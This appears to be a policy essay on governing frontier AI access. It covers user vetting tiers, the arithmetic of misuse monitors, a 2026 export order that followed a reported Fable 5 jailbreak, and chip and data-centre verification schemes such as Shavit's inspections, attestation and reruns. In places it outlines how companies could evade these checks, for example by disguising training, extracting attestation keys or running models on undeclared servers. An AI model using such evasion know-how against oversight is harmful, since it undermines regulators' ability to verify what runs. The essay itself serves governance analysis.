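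The tiers also differ in which models they cover. Some models refuse fewer requests from Blue members, but GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, does so only for Red members. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires another approval, and requests to it must come from internet addresses on an approved list. This is close to Toh and Jain's proposal to check users more strictly as models become more capable.

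Members also have to turn Daybreak on before it affects a request. If they forget, the ordinary filters apply, which protects against some careless mistakes. This doesn't protect against a thief who has taken over the account, because the thief can turn Daybreak on too.

OpenAI has therefore required individual members to have at least one hardware security key since October 1, 2026. The key is a small device that holds a secret code and uses it to answer a new challenge from OpenAI's computers at each sign-in. The code never leaves the device, and someone who has stolen only a password can't sign in. When a member registers a key, its chip provides a signed statement of which model of key it is, a form of attestation that lets OpenAI reject keys that don't meet its standard. OpenAI says members who remove their last qualifying key can lose their approval and must then verify their identity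 again.

Anthropic publishes more detail about the evidence organisations need, while OpenAI is more specific about the devices individuals must use. Neither company's guide gives the number of applicants the company has approved or refused, or of members it has later banned. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell what share of applicants a two-day review turns away. The FBI and ATF publish such figures for gun buyers and dealers.

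### Access for biologists

Far less is public about access for the life sciences. When Fable 5 came out in June, its filters also blocked ordinary users' questions about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields including cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Approval for one subject doesn't carry over to the other, so a bank's red team that can ask Claude to write an exploit still faces the same biology filters as everyone else.

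Separating biology from cybersecurity is sensible, because skill at testing the security of a bank's computers doesn't show that someone can be trusted with a pathogen. A biology programme could also use records that have no equivalent in cybersecurity, such as those of the Federal Select Agent Program. But most biologists never handle the pathogens that the Program covers, so a host that relied on its records would exclude a lot of legitimate research.

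Checking scientific credentials isn't enough either. CBS News reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Some of them may not have been trying to develop weapons, because the same experiment can help produce a vaccine or a weapon. Either way, their profession would have helped them in an application, but Anthropic blocked them because of how they used the model.

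### What each check proves

A photo ID that matches a live selfie is good evidence that a real person with that face held that document on that day. Checking for this match makes it harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts under invented names and gives investigators a name to start with if something goes wrong, but it doesn't show what the person wants to do.

A registration number proves that a business exists, but it is weak evidence on its own because in many countries anyone can set up a company quickly and cheaply. Anthropic's requirement that small testing firms be at least a year old makes it considerably stronger, because a criminal would have to plan a year ahead or take over an older company. Professional certificates show that an applicant is skilled, but the most dangerous applicants are skilled too.

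The applicant's description of its work is the hardest part to verify in advance, but it can be useful later. If a firm said it would test a bank's payment system and then asks for help with the controls of a water plant, the host has good reason to investigate. Without the description, the request about the water plant might look like any other security test.

Most of these checks happen once, before access begins, and someone else may use the account later. A hardware key proves only that somebody with the key signed in, so the owner may not be the person typing an hour later. In a large organisation, the host depends on the customer's administrators to add the right people and remove those who leave. The administrators have a reason to take care, because their company can lose its access if they are careless.

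Approved access can reach the wrong people in several ways. A member may lend an account to a friend, much as a straw buyer passes on a gun. Thieves may take over an account, perhaps by infecting a computer where the member has already signed in. A member may also sell access by relaying strangers' requests, which both companies forbid. Applicants may seek approval with false documents or a company that exists only on paper.

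Hardware keys help most against remote theft. They do little to prevent lending, because a willing owner can hand over the key too. Resale may be easier to detect, since one account that works around the clock on dozens of unrelated targets doesn't look like a small security team. Neither the documents nor the key helps much against a patient employee who misuses an account only occasionally, so the host has to rely on what it sees the employee do.

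### Searching a million users for a hundred misusers

Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers, to detect and block harmful use during conversations. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Such monitoring can cover every user, including those nobody has vetted. But because misuse is rare, even an accurate monitor mostly flags innocent people.

Suppose a host has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are misusers. Its monitor catches 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The number of flags is

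0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 = 95 + 9,999 = 10,094.

Only 95 of them are right, or fewer than one in a hundred. If a person took ten minutes to review each flag, the whole pile would take about 1,680 hours, or most of a year for one full-time employee. Small changes in the monitor's error rates matter a great deal:

| Misusers caught | Innocent users flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
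|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 99 | 29,997 | 0.3% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The more sensitive monitor in the second row catches four more misusers but also flags nearly 20,000 more innocent people. That could still be worthwhile if one of the four was going to attack a power grid and being flagged did little harm to the innocent users.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. When the classifiers block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked therefore gets a somewhat worse answer, but the same error rate would be intolerable if every flag closed an account.

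Vetting can make the flags more informative. Misusers have more to gain from an account with fewer filters, so they may be more common among applicants than among the general public. If 10 of the 100 got into a programme with 10,000 members, the first monitor would produce about 109 flags, of which nine or ten would be correct. Besides the conversation, which is all a reviewer has for an anonymous user, the reviewer would have the member's name, employer and stated purpose, and could telephone the company to ask whether it had authorised the test.

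Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days because monitoring requires records. Someone who spreads misuse over several weeks or accounts is easier to recognise if the earlier requests are still available.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed a licence requirement that the company's checks on users could not enforce. A Commerce Department letter received on June 12 required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

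Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said only that the company had to do this "to ensure compliance". On June 30 Anthropic added that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws. In Anthropic's own tests, several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce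 the one example of code that exploited a flaw.

If those tests are right, taking Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people deprived attackers of little they couldn't get elsewhere. But officials couldn't be sure on June 12 that the jailbreak would stay so limited. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that it hadn't gone through a review by other departments, and said the law didn't require one.

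Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The exemption also let foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic use the model, but it did not cover Fable 5. On June 30 the department withdrew the whole order. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively and deal with them. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but interrupted ordinary programming more often. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

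Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an AI licensing regime, though "not the one anyone asked for". It was literally a licence requirement, but it lacked most of what makes a licensing system workable. According to Anthropic, the letter didn't specify the government's security concern, so the company had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy officials. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by security researchers, accepted that governments may regulate their companies but asked for a more transparent process.

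### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, deals with the risk that exports will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

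Neither ground clearly covers a person in Toronto who types a question to Claude. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an export can occur without anything crossing a border. But a user of a hosted model never receives the weights. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code or technology, wasn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

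Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers two replies the government might make. The first is that a foreign company could train its own model on the answers, and so obtain much of the technology without the weights. The essay objects that the regulations let companies release finished software to foreigners in the United States, even though an expert can, with effort, work out some of its source code. The second is that particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, may be controlled technology. That might justify blocking those answers, but the order applied to all uses of the models, including help with recipes.

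Rozenshtein still thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. He found the case for controlling weights much clearer than the case for controlling remote use. A rule limited to weights would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes software for lawsuits and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its product, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and asked the court to cancel the order.

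Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. No ruling on the main question seems to have followed, so it is unclear whether the government could issue a similar order again. Kessler evidently thinks it could, since he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

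### Conditions a host has never recorded

The order applied to people who were neither American citizens nor lawful permanent residents. A host can often use an internet address to estimate where a user is, but location is a poor guide to nationality. The order could have covered a French student in Boston, but it did not cover an American tourist in Paris.

Checking passports wouldn't have been enough. A French citizen with permanent residence in the United States was allowed to use the models, so Anthropic would have needed residence papers too. A driving licence, which Anthropic accepts for its security programme, usually doesn't show citizenship. With business accounts, the host may know that a company is American without knowing its employees' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers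 to consider whether they now needed internal controls on users' nationality.

The exemption of June 26 was fairly simple to apply because it licensed organisations by name, whereas licensing much the same model by nationality had been impossible. Anthropic already knew which organisations were its partners, and it didn't have to check their employees' nationalities because the exemption included foreign employees.

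R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The June order partly contradicts this. Anthropic's computers were a chokepoint that let the company turn the models off worldwide by midnight, but they were little help in sorting millions of people by a fact nobody had collected. A host can apply a new rule within hours if it depends on something already in the customer's record, such as the type of account or membership of a vetted programme. Otherwise lawmakers need to give the host time to collect the information, or accept that it may have to shut out everyone in the meantime.

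A host could prepare for future rules by collecting each user's nationality, age, occupation and anything else the rules might mention. It would then hold sensitive documents on a huge number of people, even if the rules were never made.

### What vetting costs

Thieves want identity documents, as the Discord breach showed, and the theft of conversation records can do more harm. A security team's requests may describe unrepaired flaws in its employer's systems. Anthropic acknowledged in June that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". The company lets some organisations with an exemption use the security programme without data retention, and it plans to let others store the records on cloud systems they control. That would reduce the damage from a break-in at Anthropic. Independent researchers on ordinary subscriptions are less likely to have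 these options.

Both companies also limit independent researchers to the lower tier, although a person working alone can find serious flaws. An individual with Anthropic's Defense Access can confirm that a flaw exists, but only organisations can get the tier that allows developing an exploit for it. An independent researcher can qualify for that tier as a small firm only with a registered business and a certified colleague.

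The companies have reasonable grounds for favouring organisations over individuals. An organisation has more to lose, and its staff may notice a colleague's misuse, whereas nobody supervises a person working alone. Individuals can still do a good deal of security work with the general models, and more with the lower tier. The case for favouring organisations is strongest for techniques that could do great damage. It is weaker when the applicant is a researcher who has reported flaws responsibly for ten years, because that record may be better evidence of good intentions than a company's registration number. Hosts could let established organisations vouch for such people, as referees do for British gun owners.

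Rejected applicants may never learn the reason. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind the result, though applicants sometimes get another attempt. Daybreak isn't available in every region, so some applicants can't succeed whatever evidence they have. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but its guide describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

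Companies have some reason to keep their methods secret, because a detailed explanation would help a fraudster do better next time. They could also argue that a private business may choose its customers, and that a refused applicant can go to a competitor or use a downloadable model. But competitors may apply similar rules, and the attackers whom vetting is supposed to stop can use downloadable models too.

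OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected and apologised. Those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. Americans who fail a gun background check can at least appeal, and some succeed. A company could offer a similar appeal without revealing its methods. It could give a broad reason for its decision, such as an unreadable document or insufficient evidence of a business, and have a person who didn't make that decision review the case.

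## Checking what runs in a data centre

Anthropic and OpenAI can vet their customers, but somebody also has to check companies like them. A regulator can look for physical evidence instead of relying on a company's own account, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The table lists this evidence from coarsest to finest.

| Check | What goes in | What it can show | Main cost | Does it work today? |
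|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and satellite images | Power records, photographs | A large data centre exists, and roughly how large it is | Low | Yes |
| Chip sales | Serial numbers, buyers' names | Who first bought the chips | Record-keeping by sellers | Yes, until someone resells them |
| Cloud customer records | Names, payments, chips rented | Who rented how much computing | Identity checks | Yes, if the cloud company is honest |
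| Workload patterns | Network traffic, electric current | Whether chips are probably training a model or running one | Sensors and analysis | Partly |
| Attestation | A statement signed by the chip | Which software the chip started with | Secure chips, inspections for tampering | Yes, but it seldom identifies the model |
| Reruns and cryptographic proofs | Fingerprints of the weights, inputs and outputs | A particular model produced a particular output | Small for reruns, very large for proofs | Mostly prototypes |

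### Electricity and buildings

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, would need at least 11,600 Nvidia H100s to finish in 100 days. The H100 is a widely used AI chip that can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, cites Nvidia's data sheet for a server with eight H100s, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, the run would use nearly 15 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. It would need more in practice, because the chips rarely reach full speed and the building needs cooling.

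An electricity company would almost certainly notice a customer of that size, and satellites can photograph the substation and the cooling equipment. But neither source shows whether the chips are training a model, running one or forecasting the weather. A company could also avoid notice by dividing the work between several sites, generating its own power, or putting the chips in a data centre that it built for something else. A single eight-chip server would be even harder to detect, because it uses only about as much power as an electric shower.

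### Chip sales and the Chip Security Act

Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so recording the first buyer of each one is fairly easy. Resales are harder to track, as they are with guns. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

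The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require checks on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism for verifying whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose from options including on-site audits, company statements and signals from the chip itself. These differ greatly in strength, since a company that has resold its chips can also sign a false statement. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

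A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a random number and timing how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the trip from a server in Singapore to the chip and back takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. To cheat, an owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it in another machine near the server.

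The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

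The bill now has a good chance of passing. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. By December 8 the House version of the defence bill included all three, and Congress was expected to vote within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

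A licensing authority can learn little about how a chip is used from where it is, because the owner can keep it at the declared location while renting it to a stranger on another continent.

### Customers of cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud computing companies could be gatekeepers. Besides refusing customers, they could secure the models on their machines, keep records and verify what customers are doing. They already bill customers by the chip and the hour, which gives an upper limit on the computation used. A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, half the amount above which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

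A cloud customer's bill doesn't prove who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

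Without such a rule, it is also harder to control remote access to chips. A Chinese company that rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre doesn't import anything. The House's remote-access bill would cover such rentals, but a cloud company could apply it only if it knew who its customers were.

An uncooperative customer could rent through a front company, use a provider in a country with laxer rules, or spread the work over several providers so that each sees only a small part. Regulators could detect the last of these by combining the providers' records. Some of the largest developers, including Google, train models in their own data centres, so the records would come from the company under investigation.

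### Telling training from other work

During training, thousands of chips typically work in step for weeks and exchange updates over very fast connections. Chips that run a finished model respond to requests, and small groups of them can work independently. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could tell the two workloads apart without reading customers' data, using information they mostly already have.

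A customer could disguise training by mixing it with other work or slowing it down, so researchers are looking at physical signs that may be harder to fake. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used sensors to measure the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip while it trained models, ran them and did work unrelated to AI. Some recordings included training hidden inside a workload declared as running a model. This is the right kind of test, because a cheat would do the same. But it is much easier to put a sensor on one chip in a laboratory than on 50,000 chips in somebody else's building, and a real cheat could keep adjusting the workload to look innocent.

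A regulator could also make large training runs impractical in a building meant only for running models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier proposal to use network equipment to limit how fast machines can exchange data. Answering users' requests needs little of this traffic, but ordinary training would become extremely slow. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a cable, and the limit would gradually become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication between machines.

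### Shavit's scheme for inspecting chips

Much of this research builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a scheme for detecting companies that break rules on training. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Shavit assumes that a company would cheat only if it could still appear to comply.

At random moments, a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, would pause the chip and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The company would keep the copy, and the chip would store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from those weights. If the company later handed over different weights, their hash wouldn't match the stored one. The company would also keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Governments would track chip sales to know which chips each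 company owned.

Inspectors would then choose some of those chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes of the model weights. For each hash, the company would have to produce a training transcript that would have led to those weights. Refusing would count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

The number of chips to inspect depends on the chance, *q*, that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the forbidden run:

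*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e<sup>−*fm*</sup>).

*H* is the number of operations in the run, *a* is the number a chip performs in a day, *T* is the run's length in days, and *C* is the number of chips the company owns. The first part of the formula is therefore the share of the company's chips that the run needs. The second part is the chance that a chip has saved at least one copy since the last round of inspections, if it saves *f* copies a day on average and the rounds are *m* days apart.

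If inspectors examine *n* chips over the course of the run, they miss the evidence with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To catch the company with probability *P*, they need

*n* ≥ log(1 − *P*)/log(1 − *q*).

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses 4,030 of them for a year on a run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is about 4% of its chips. With one copy every ten days on average and monthly inspections, 95% of those chips will hold a copy, so *q* is about 3.8%. Inspecting 60 chips a year then gives a 90% chance of catching the company. Smaller runs are harder to catch:

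| Operations in the run | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, owner of 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3, from 2020) | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 412,000 | Too few chips | 58 |

Strictly, the calculation applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a copy from the first half of such a run would show only permitted training. A regulator can correct for this by halving the limit it uses in the formula. Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and inspectors would then have to treat all their chips as one stock.

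Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in the world, if there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021, so governments that agreed on such a scheme could staff it. But the estimate assumes that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year and that inspectors know where all the chips are.

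These checks also have technical gaps. Inspectors can't repeat an entire training run to check a transcript, because that would take as much computing as the original. Shavit had no reliable way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. Companies already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Someone determined to cheat would try to use exempt or unrecorded chips for forbidden training and run only permitted work on the declared ones.

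### Whether to trust the chip

Inspectors also need to know that a company hasn't replaced the logging firmware, and attestation provides some evidence of this. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, which the chip uses to sign a statement of the software it has started. The inspector verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key. Nvidia's H100 already supports this, and the check takes very little computing.

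Standard attestation covers the firmware and the chip's settings, but the same firmware can run thousands of different models. To identify the model, trusted software on the machine would have to calculate a hash of the weights and include it in the signed statement. The regulator would then compare that hash with a list of hashes of approved models. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so even a harmless update would need a new entry on the list.

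The owner of a chip can take it apart. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. Anyone with such a key can sign false statements. Shavit expected such attacks, so the scheme includes physical inspections. Most attacks on the hardware leave damage that an inspector can find, but only by visiting in person.

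Later researchers have tried to depend less on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. The layers include security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and information from people such as whistleblowers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that many agreements could be verified without speculative new technology, even if states tried hard to cheat, though verifying some would require large investments in equipment.

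Cankaya and colleagues' design uses separate devices to record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a group of AI machines, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. The fingerprints commit the company to one version of events, which inspectors can test later, but they don't show by themselves whether the company obeyed a rule.

### Proving which model gave an answer

The simplest test is to repeat some of the work. A company gives inspectors the hash of its approved model and a fingerprint of each request and answer. The inspectors pick some requests at random, run the approved model on a machine they trust, and compare the answers. If the company had secretly used another model for 10,000 of a million requests, and inspectors repeated one request in a thousand, their chance of missing every false answer would be about 1 in 22,000. The test would require 0.1%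 as much computing as the original work.

Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the order in which a chip adds them, so the same model may give slightly different results on two machines. A checker can allow for small differences, but a cheat might then hide something within that allowance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) aims to reproduce the results exactly without slowing the model down, so that a checker would not need to allow for any difference.

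Reruns require a machine that both sides trust with the company's weights, which may be worth billions of dollars. A zero-knowledge proof, the method that lets people prove their age without revealing their birthday, removes the need for such a machine. The company computes a proof that weights with a certain hash turned a given input into a given output, and the inspector can verify it without seeing the weights. But these proofs are slow to compute. *zkLLM*, published by Sun, Li and Zhang in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and leading models are far larger.

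A company can defeat either method by running the forbidden model on a machine that it hasn't declared. A proof that one model wrote an answer doesn't show what else the company is running, so inspectors still need the cruder checks on chips and electricity.

### Running a model takes far fewer chips

Most of the checks above work best on large training runs. A finished model can run on far less hardware. One with 500 billion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes if each weight uses one byte, and a server with eight H200s has more than twice that much memory, so it can run the model without a fast connection to other servers. An operator who needs more capacity can run identical copies in different cities, each answering its own requests.

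If the company with 100,000 chips secretly ran a forbidden model on one such server for a year, inspectors would have to examine about 30,000 chips to have a 90% chance of finding it under Shavit's formula, compared with 60 for the large training run. Even that figure assumes the firmware also saves copies of weights when a chip is only running a model.

A regulator can find a service with millions of users because it needs thousands of chips and the company has to advertise it. A group that wants a model to look for flaws in a power company's software may need just one server. Inspectors who know who owns that server may still not know who operates the model, since the owner may have rented the server to a company acting for someone else. Shavit explicitly excluded the running of copied models, and these methods largely cannot check small-scale private use.

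### Auditors and resident evaluators

People can notice things that sensors miss, and inspections need little new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits would combine short-notice visits, hardware checks and monitoring for active deception. The paper quotes researchers who called these audits "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

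The American government is starting with much milder, voluntary measures. In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to deadlines. By December 31, each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

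The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before minimum standards exist to audit against. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Under a voluntary scheme, a company can also limit what an auditor sees, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has some reason not to complain. Even so, an outsider with access to staff and records may find mistakes that a careless company would want to correct.

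The SAFE AI Act draft would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and limits their stay to seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. A resident evaluator at an AI company could attend meetings, ask an engineer why a group of servers is suddenly busy, and learn what normal work looks like. Evaluators would be expensive to place in hundreds of companies but quite cheap to place in five or six. The bill's details could still change, because its sponsors asked for comments when they published the outline in November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

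### Unreleased models inside the company

A company's own use of an unreleased model is hard to police even when inspectors know the building, every chip in it and who owns it. The chips are legal, the electricity use is normal, and no customer sees the model. The violation would be employees using the model before anyone had assessed it. Such a model can do damage outside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

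A list of approved hashes is little help here. Training changes the weights constantly, so a developer produces thousands of versions that aren't on any list, and it has to run some of them to find out what they can do. The regulator must exempt development from the rule, and a company can then pass off real use as development. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to repair the company's training software, checks the repair and keeps it. The engineer has both tested the model and used it. An electricity meter would show much the same reading whether a thousand copies of the model were doing research or being tested.

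A law could instead set the threshold by scale or access, for example by requiring an assessment before a model runs on more than a set number of chips, or before it can change the company's own code or reach the internet. An evaluator could check compliance using access records and network traffic. The company would control many of those records, so the evaluator would need the right to copy them as they were made, before anyone could edit them.

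California relies more on companies' own reports. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California implements the law to influence AI governance elsewhere. Officials can compare the developers' summaries with an inspector's findings, but a company that conceals a model will presumably leave it out of its summaries too.

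Employees may be the best source in that case. Large-scale internal use involves many people, and one of them might mention it to a resident evaluator or contact a whistleblower hotline. But if three trusted engineers keep a model on a few servers, the evaluator may work in the same building for years without hearing of it.

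## Models run on private computers

Someone who has downloaded a model can run it at home without a cloud company or other host, and without an internet connection. The enforcer then doesn't know that a model is running, which model it is, or who is using it, whereas an inspector visiting a data centre knows where it is. How many people can run a model at home depends on how powerful a computer it needs.

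### What it takes to run a model at home

The computer has to hold the model's weights in memory. A model with *N* weights, each stored in *b* bits, takes up

*Nb*/8 bytes.

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, but owners can round them to four bits with a fairly small loss of quality. A model with 70 billion weights then needs 35 gigabytes. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At four bits each, those weights would need 1,400 gigabytes.

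| Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Computers that could hold the 4-bit version | Launch price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | One Nvidia DGX Spark (128 GB) | $3,999 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Two Apple Mac Studios (512 GB each) | About $19,000 |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Four Apple Mac Studios | About $38,000 |

A computer running one of the larger models needs some spare memory for the operating system and the text the model is processing. Memory chips have become scarce since these computers came out, so a buyer in December 2026 should expect to pay more.

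Even the most expensive of these set-ups costs about as much as a new car, fits on a desk and looks like ordinary office equipment. It is also slow, so it might suit a patient attacker with one target, but not somebody who wants to attack a thousand companies at once.

A person who needs more speed can rent servers from a cloud company. Kimi K3 is too big for one server with eight H200 chips, so it would take two. If the company charged $4 an hour for each chip, the two servers would cost $64 an hour. The company could then control access to them, which makes the largest models harder to use in secret than smaller ones.

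### How long hosted models stay ahead

The research organisation Epoch AI measures how long downloadable models take to match the best hosted one. Its *Open-weight models* puts the average delay in general ability since January 2026 at four months. The delay in hacking ability was six to seven months in October, when the best downloadable model by Epoch AI's measure was GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai.

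Government testers have reached similar figures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, had about the same general ability as an OpenAI model from the previous December and about the same hacking ability as an Anthropic model from February. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

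CAISI seemed to find the opposite trend in May, when its tests of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, showed the gap widening (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#21)*). The two institutes tested different abilities, but both could be right even if they had tested the same one. If hosted models improve faster than before, a shorter delay in months can still mean a bigger difference in ability.

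AISI warned that its result didn't show whether downloadable models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two hosted models made in April. By December, one downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, apparently had, doing as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported the release of its weights in late November. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the delay was between five and six months. Anthropic has released newer versions of Mythos since then.

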